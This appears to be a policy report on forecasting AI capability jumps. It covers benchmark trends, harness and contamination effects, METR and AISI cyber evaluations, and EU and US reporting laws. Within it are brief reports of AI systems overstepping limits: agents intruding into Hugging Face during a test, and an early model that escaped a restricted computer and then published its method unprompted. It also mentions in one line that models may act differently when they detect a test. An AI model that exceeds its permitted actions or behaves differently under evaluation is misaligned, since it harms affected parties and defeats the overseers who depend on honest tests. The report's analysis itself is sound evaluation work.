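Lewis compares capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one point on a mathematics test isn't always the same increase in ability. If one pupil gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that she is 50 percent better. For that, the score would have to closely match her skill at answering such questions, and that skill would have to closely match her mathematical ability in general. An approximate match is enough to rank the pupils but not to measure how far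 apart they are.

Another difficulty with the ECI is that Epoch AI assumes the logistic curve that determines how large a gain in capability each gain in score represents. In a comparison that Lewis cites, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4 percent, so the data don't show which is right. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad trend much the same. It would mostly alter the gaps between neighbouring models, which are the ones that matter for judging whether the latest release was a jump.

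Whether Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was far above the trend or on it depends on the scale used for extrapolation. If the best score had continued to rise by the same number of percentage points per day as it did between March and 24 July, it would have reached about 40 percent on 3 September. Astra scored 62.7 percent, more than 20 points higher. Extrapolating in log-odds, the scale that Mertens and colleagues used to study training compute, gives between 60 and 68 percent, depending on the exact starting date in March, and Astra's score falls within that range. Two earlier scores are too few to establish a trend on either scale, but more data would not remove the need to choose one.

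Lewis also argues that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark designers want tests that separate current models, and in 2024 they began to produce many tests of mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Part of the ECI's faster growth since then, and perhaps part of o1's lead, may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as he would expect if this were true.

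Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The older benchmarks might have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them are recent ones that score near the top. According to Lewis, Epoch AI also found an acceleration similar to the ECI's in mathematics scores and METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. He thinks the first two measures share the ECI's problem. He also notes that time horizons, taken literally, would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

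The word "jump" can still mean that an advance was far above the trend on a stated benchmark, using a scale and starting date that the analyst chose beforehand. Such a jump does not show that the model is twice as capable, or that it improved more than another model did on a different test. Comparisons that depend only on order are safer. The finding that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as an eight-month-old American model would hold however the scale was stretched, as long as the models stayed in the same order.

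Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because a government cares directly about jobs and output. But these measures can lag too far behind capability to give early warning. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew after its models came out. His more useful suggestion for early warning is to replace general questions about capability with specific ones, such as whether AI poses a serious cybersecurity risk.

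### Saturation and the end of FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, became saturated quickly. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems, and 14 months later Astra scored 97.6 percent.

Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's comparison with other models, in which Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent and Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent. The percentages match 40 correct answers out of 41 for Astra, 36 for Fable 5 and 30 for Opus 5, which would put Astra four problems ahead of Fable 5. Epoch AI counts 43 problems in the current set, so the scoring may have excluded two.

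On a log-odds scale, those four problems amount to a gain of 1.7. Getting one fewer right would have reduced the gain to 1.0, and solving all 41 would have made it infinite. An analyst can therefore tell that Astra is good enough to solve nearly everything in the set, but not how much better it is than that. Astra later solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

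*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests a marked advance on tasks the model does without writing out its reasoning, but warns that the available tasks were too short to measure the advance properly.

The usual fix is a harder test. Two days before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and the problems are written in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Unsolved problems should take longer to run out, and they have no answer key for a model to memorise. But nobody knows how hard they are, so a sudden rise in the score could mean several were easier than they looked.

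Each replacement benchmark also interrupts the record. An official who followed FrontierMath Tier 4 from its launch would have had about a year of useful scores before having to start again without a trend.

### Leaked problems and faulty tests

If a model's training data includes a test problem, the model may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and it makes a model look better than it is. A faulty test can make a model look worse than it is by marking a correct answer wrong.

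OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs that Pimpale and colleagues used for their forecasts. Its audit, published in February 2026, found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI also examined the 138 tasks that models failed most often. At least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by accepting only one way of writing a fix when another works just as well.

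That comes to about 82 tasks, or one sixth of the benchmark. The share of faulty tasks among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones most likely to be faulty. A model that scored well above 80 percent may therefore have been very good at fixing bugs, or it may have memorized what the tests required. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well. It has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, since newer tests can have the same faults. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

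Contamination seems to have greatly inflated one of Astra's cybersecurity scores. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The rebuilt tasks may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination exactly. The lower score is probably more informative for an official, and more worrying than it sounds. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's statement that Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's browser engine during testing.

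Keeping the problems secret is the most direct protection. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on hidden tasks. It calls one set "semi-private" and another fully private, and Astra's results are on the semi-private set. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for faulty problems.

### One model with two scores on the same day

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on 3 September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Both were for the same model on the same games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's moves back to the game and controls what the model can remember.

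OpenAI had pointed out the problem five weeks earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. It found that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the software kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

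A gain of 25 points without any change to the model is almost as large as the gain in the best official score between March and July. OpenAI had an interest in finding a reason for Sol's poor result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also found large differences between harnesses. With the standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much it reasoned. With the "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's memory features, every score was between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The adapter runs also cost less, at $18,817 for the best score compared with $26,098 with the standard harness.

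Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large gain. There is no equally good comparison with OpenAI's memory features, because Sol's 38.3 percent was on the public games, which seem to be easier.

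Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's scores depend too much on how OpenAI set up the tests. That is a good reason to reject the 99.9 percent score as evidence of a jump over earlier models. But customers use Astra with its memory switched on, so an official who wants to know what they could do with it should look at the higher score, and use the lower one to follow the trend. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness.

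### How far ahead benchmarks could have warned

Astra's own scores were published when the model was released, so only earlier models' scores could give any warning, and they gave some. Epoch AI based its ECI trend line on models released up to 9 June 2026, 86 days before Astra, and the line's prediction for September was off by less than two points.

A longer forecast would have been less accurate but still useful. A line fitted to the scores of the nine reasoning models that set records up to December 2025 reaches about 163.8 on the day of Astra's release. An analyst using that line almost nine months ahead would have underestimated the frontier by two to three points, or about two to three months of progress. The calculation uses Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the scores, which may differ slightly from the figures available in December 2025.

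Using the December line would also have changed whether Astra counted as a jump. A score of 167 is just far enough above that line to count, while 166 is not. Estimates for single models are much less precise than one point. Fable 5's 90 percent confidence interval, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. An office would need to decide in advance how often to update its trend, and should treat results this close to the threshold as undecided.

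These forecasts require no inside information, and anyone can repeat them. They are also fairly difficult to manipulate. A developer can choose which results to publish and train a model for particular tests, but Epoch AI runs some of its own tests and collects others from independent groups. It suspects that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the ECI may overstate how close those models are to the frontier. The main weakness of the forecasts is that they are not specific. Both lines describe the best model in the world at a given date, whoever makes it, so neither would have pointed to OpenAI or cybersecurity in particular.

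### What else was public before September

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 415 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment on 23 May 2026. That is enough for roughly 190,000 chips if each needs as much power as those in xAI's first GB200 cluster. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips, so the site was large enough, although OpenAI has not said that it trained Astra there. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, which suggests that some training took place that spring or later.

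Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* attributes the attack to an OpenAI model without naming it, so it is safer to treat the incident as a sign of what the company's systems could do than as a preview of Astra's abilities.

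OpenAI gave the clearest warning on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety rules. Business Standard describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws and attack well-defended systems largely without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached this level. The first customers received the model two days later, and OpenAI promised ordinary subscribers access over the following days.

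The August notice identified the developer, the model and the dangerous ability, which no trend line or satellite image could do. It came 27 days before the limited release and slightly longer before the general release. The public had this warning only because OpenAI chose to publish it. A company might exaggerate a model's abilities to attract attention, but OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, which made the notice more credible.

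OpenAI has since released a successor, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains over Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and nine points on one of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. These figures are OpenAI's own and measure different abilities from ARC-AGI-3, so they don't show whether Astra was a jump. Artificial Analysis now gives the original Astra 57 on yet another version of its index.

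### Case record

The up-to-date ECI trend gave no sign of a jump, and none occurred on that index. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply in July, but whether Astra then exceeded the trend depends on the scale used. OpenAI's notice correctly signalled a jump in cybersecurity, but it was not a public benchmark.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Benchmarks | ECI trend pointing to about 164 in September 2026 | Almost nine months before Astra, two to three points too low |
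| March 2026 | Benchmarks | Best ARC-AGI-3 score of 0.50% | More than five months before Astra |
| 23 May 2026 | Chips | About 415 MW for computing at Abilene | 103 days before Astra, link to its training unknown |
| 9 June 2026 | Benchmarks | Last record in the ECI trend, which pointed to 165 in September | 86 days before Astra |
| 16 July 2026 | Incident | Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion | 49 days before Astra |
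| 24 July 2026 | Benchmarks | Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 | 41 days before Astra |
| 29 July 2026 | Benchmarks | Two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on public games | 36 days before Astra |
| 7 August 2026 | Company statement | Possible Critical cybersecurity capability | 27 days before Astra's limited release |
| 1 September 2026 | Company statement | Critical level confirmed | Two days before the limited release |
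| 3 September 2026 | Benchmarks | Astra at 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Day of limited release |
| September 2026 | Benchmarks | Astra at 166 or 167 on the ECI, close to trend | After limited release |

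## Tests before general release in the case of Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI published Astra's benchmark scores on the day the first customers received the model. Some evaluators get earlier access to a model from its developer. Anthropic gave evaluators such access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it never put on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

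### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, dates the model's first widespread use inside the company to 24 February 2026. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic, so it first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. METR tested an early version in March. On 26 March Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had accidentally left descriptions of the model in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic then called the model "a step change" and confirmed that early-access customers were trying it.

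On 7 April Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release this model generally but hoped to offer other models of its class once it had new safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first results later that month.

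On 9 June Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it.

Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview 42 days before its limited release to the Glasswing partners and 105 days before Fable 5's release. METR tested it in March, between 7 and 37 days before the limited release and between 70 and 100 days before Fable 5. The public learned of the model from the leak, 12 days before the limited release and 75 days before Fable 5, but saw no test results until 7 April.

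METR's test came too late to warn anyone about internal use, which already carried risks. In one exercise, an early version escaped from a restricted computer, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them internally.

Government officials learned about the model at different times. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports Anthropic's statement that it briefed senior US officials before any external release. If "external release" includes the release to early-access customers, those officials knew by 26 March. The briefings covered attack and defence, according to the Miami Herald.

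The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) lists the Commerce Department and CISA, the main US cyber defence agency, among those briefed, and says the National Security Agency received access. More than 40 organisations had the model by 21 April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA was not among them, so the agency could prepare for what Anthropic had described but could not test it.

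According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers later still, on 7 and 8 May, about a month before Fable 5's release. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee were briefed in mid-May, less than four weeks before the release.

### Partial progress in a simulated attack

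One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 linked steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, averaged 16 steps.

A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model up to Opus 4.6 and then 30 percent for Mythos Preview. Anyone watching that score would have had no warning, because small chances of failure multiply over a long chain. As an illustration, suppose that a model has the same chance p of completing each step and stops at its first failure:

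chance of finishing = p³²

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³²

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

The average more than doubles between the first two rows, but ten attempts would probably produce no complete run in either case, so the improvement shows up in the average long before the first success.

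By this formula, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 22 percent of its attempts, and one that averages 22 steps about 46 percent. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished three of ten. The later steps are therefore probably harder than the earlier ones, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. Still, an official should not assume that a model averaging 16 steps is halfway to a successful attack.

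The partial scores were available before AISI published its results for Mythos Preview. An earlier AISI paper covered Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) takes its figures for the older models from that paper. By contrast, when Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A count that close to zero doesn't show whether a model nearly succeeds or is far from succeeding. Mythos Preview then succeeded reliably in a formal version of the same test.

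On 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) also describes this result. If both versions had the same chance of success, a difference that large between their results would still appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it probably was better. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model and can be out of date within weeks, even without a new release.

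The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but cannot say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

### Extrapolating a trend that was speeding up

AISI also estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at 80 percent reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of this horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

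A forecast based on the earlier trend could have been far too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Projecting that forward to 7 April 2026 gives about 28 minutes at the slower rate and about 40 at the faster one. Under the same test conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

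No single model was responsible for the trend in the February estimate, since leaving out any one changed the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This did not show that the next model would follow the trend. The drop in the estimated doubling time was a better warning, because a figure that nearly halves in three months suggests that forecasts based on the old one are too low. However, the February figure was an internal estimate that AISI described publicly in May.

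Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of the ECI. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is good evidence of a capability jump, but Epoch AI published it on 11 June, two days after Fable 5 came out.

The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws that someone has already identified. Epoch AI is less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they may have found more because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, reported that Mythos Preview found only one minor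 flaw. The security company AISLE says that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The break from the trend was less clear for software in general. AISI calculates that METR's 80 percent horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview in the data and every 4 months with it. The break appears larger on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, where recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts divide the timeline. An official following METR's trend alone would have expected a strong model but would not have known that it would be exceptional at cyberattacks.

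### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. In most cases it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as its length, t. It then runs the model six times on each task and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

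A stronger model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly its chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those chances of success.

METR can locate these points only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. METR (2026) reports that just 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more. A model that completes most of those provides little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR therefore considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable and says only that the early Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours.

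Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach this limit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' figures less.

Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was still short enough to measure, at 3 hours 6 minutes. In METR data copied by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50 percent horizons of Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were about 5 to 10 times their 80 percent horizons. The same ratios would put Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon between 17 and 32 hours. A blog post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, extrapolated from Opus 4.6 to get 87 hours. METR's tasks cannot show which estimate is closer.

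METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that it needed longer tasks. Building them is slow because a person may have to spend several days on each one before METR knows how long it takes. AISI also lacks long tasks, with only six that take eight hours or more and none that takes longer than 12.

### What forecasters expected

Experts did not anticipate METR's result. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, a survey asked for the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 3 among the general public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

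METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Mythos Preview had come within 18 minutes of the median expert forecast with almost eight months to go.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about 7.1 months. That is almost exactly the long-run rate METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure. The experts therefore forecast roughly as if the faster growth since 2024 would not continue. Extending the recent doubling time of 4.2 months would have given about 6 hours.

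The forecasters could read Anthropic's own results, which came out two weeks before the survey began. They did not have METR's estimate, although METR had tested the model in March. Seeing that estimate would probably have improved their forecasts more than another round of discussion.

### Access, time and effort

These tests were possible only because Anthropic supplied the model. Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview, which version they tested and when. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful, so AISI's independent results were more convincing than Anthropic's own claims. But a developer that wanted to avoid attention could decline to share its model.

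By mid-August METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, partly because its capacity is limited, so a missing result does not show that a model is ordinary. As of 6 October, its latest logged update was from 8 May. Newer results exist for cybersecurity. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

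Even willing developers give testers little time. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and Mythos Preview reached partners six weeks after its first internal use. In an external test of AI research, the model rediscovered four of five insights from an unpublished project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers attributed the miss partly to a lack of time, so they treated the result as a minimum.

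Scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the 32-step attack, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. When estimating time horizons, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that cap models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. An attacker who can spend more on computing than the testers did could get better results from the same model.

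Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

Results for Mythos Preview are harder to interpret because they come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI found that several comparisons of its cyberattack ability with GPT-5.5's used an early version. Some commentators had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better, but the version partners received in April was much stronger. METR's time horizon estimate is also for an early version, so it may understate the April version's capabilities.

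### Chips, money and hiring

Data on computing, funding and hiring did not indicate that Anthropic's next model would be exceptional at cybersecurity. Data centres look the same whatever skills a model learns. Anthropic's $30 billion funding round closed 12 days before employees began using Mythos Preview, but the money could have paid for progress in any field. Retention figures from 2025 suggested that Anthropic was good at keeping its researchers, but did not show what they were working on.

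More detailed data might not have helped. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, which it says it cannot describe publicly because the research is sensitive. It gave external reviewers more details, but an outsider could not have learned of these advances by counting chips or tracking the company's loans. The earlier cyber tests were the only evidence before the leak that pointed to the right ability.

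### Case record

Tests on earlier models showed rapid progress in cybersecurity, but the jump was larger than they suggested. Tests on Mythos Preview showed which developer had made the jump and in which ability, though at first only those Anthropic chose to inform knew the results. Timings below are relative to Fable 5's general release on 9 June 2026.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed | Timing |
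|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Special tests | Cyber time horizon doubling every 8 months | Over six months before; too slow |
| 12 February 2026 | Investment | Anthropic's $30 billion round, no sign of cyber ability | 117 days before |
| February 2026 | Special tests, internal to AISI | Doubling every 4.7 months | Over three months before; still too slow |
| 24 February 2026 | Internal use | Early version of Mythos Preview in wide use at Anthropic | 105 days before |
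| March 2026 | Special tests, confidential | METR's evaluation of an early version | 70 to 100 days before |
| 26 March 2026 | Leak | Unreleased model with strong cyber ability | 75 days before |
| 7 April 2026 | Limited release and company report | Large advance in cybersecurity | 63 days before |
| April 2026 | Special tests | 32-step attack finished in 3 of 10 attempts | About six to nine weeks before |
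| 8 May 2026 | Special tests | METR horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% reliability | 32 days before |
| 13 May 2026 | Special tests | Newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts | 27 days before |
| 11 June 2026 | Benchmarks | Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend | Two days after |

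## Reporting rules and proposals for combining indicators

Anthropic decided which officials learned about Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but a reporting law can take that decision away from a developer. By the end of 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed such laws, although New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ most in how early a government learns about a model, and the earliest notices contain little about what the model can do.

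### What developers must report, and when

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned runs. Owners also had to report clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. xAI's Colossus 1 reached that size in September 2024, while the order was in force.

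President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) considers two federal bodies that might now receive such reports, the export-control office BIS and the testing centre CAISI. Neither can compel a developer even to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act now provides the earliest notice about a particular model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

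Developers usually know in advance that a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation does so in less than three days. The Act's drafters expected this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers plan large runs and allocate the computing beforehand. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines state that notice may be due before training ends.

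If the duty had applied to Grok 3, and xAI had settled its plans by the day the cluster was full, notice would have been due 154 days before the release. By then the public had known about the site for more than three months, so the notice would mainly have confirmed that a large model was coming. A notice would have been more informative for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI trained it for months before outsiders could estimate the size of the run.

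In the notice, developers must estimate training compute to within 30 percent and explain their method. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), they include the compute used to generate training material but leave out failed experiments and runs done purely for research. The Commission therefore learns who is training a large model and roughly how large it is, but not what it will be good at. It also learns nothing about experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

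The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The requests concerned security, outside evaluations, training data and the monitoring of models already on the market, so they were compliance checks rather than early warnings.

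The main changes since October 2026 also concern enforcement. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In mid-November the AI Office also presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The July 2026 amendments did not remove the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists those duties as already applying, and the postponements concern high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

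California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, but they can do so on the same day.

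The more useful duty concerns models that the public can't yet use. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. If a developer filed at the end of each calendar quarter, a summary covering such a model would arrive on 31 March. That is 70 days before Fable 5 came out, but only seven days before the limited release and five days after the leak.

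New York's RAISE Act gives less early notice than it seems to. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership. The first information about a model would probably come from the regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers must send to a new state office. This duty follows California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two laws closer together. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deployment, and large ones pay a share of the cost of administering the disclosure rules.

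Illinois's SB 315 requires regular summaries of risk from internal use, as California's and New York's laws do, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits start only in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit could reveal that a developer's earlier reports were unreliable, but an annual audit is too slow to warn of a capability jump in a particular model.

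| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Earliest notice about a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Planned run above 10²⁶ operations | Before training |
| EU AI Act | In force | Run expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Before or during training |
| California SB 53 | In force | Summary of risk from internal use | After training, often before release |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Summary of risk from internal use | After training, often before release |
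| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Summary of risk from internal use | After training, often before release |

All three states also require reports after serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. An incident during internal use could reveal a model's abilities before its release, as the Hugging Face intrusion did in July 2026. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that incident.

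The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, could fill part of the gap. It would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on risks from internal use, along with incident reports within 72 hours. This would give the federal government roughly the same information California already receives.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Most of these rules depend on a compute threshold. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that compute is a poor measure of risk. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones, and better data, further training and longer reasoning can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. A fixed number written into law becomes outdated as these changes occur. She recommended adjusting thresholds over time and combining them with other measures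 of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Outsiders can partly verify the figure, and a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler therefore proposed using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Other evidence, such as tests for dangerous abilities, should determine which precautions a developer has to take.

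Hooker's objection is strong against treating a large training run as a sign of danger, or a small one as a sign of safety. GPT-5 probably took less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, and DeepSeek-V3 used only about a third of the EU threshold. But these cases are weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter, which only has to catch most of the models worth examining.

Even a compute threshold used as a filter needs regular adjustment. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher rate.

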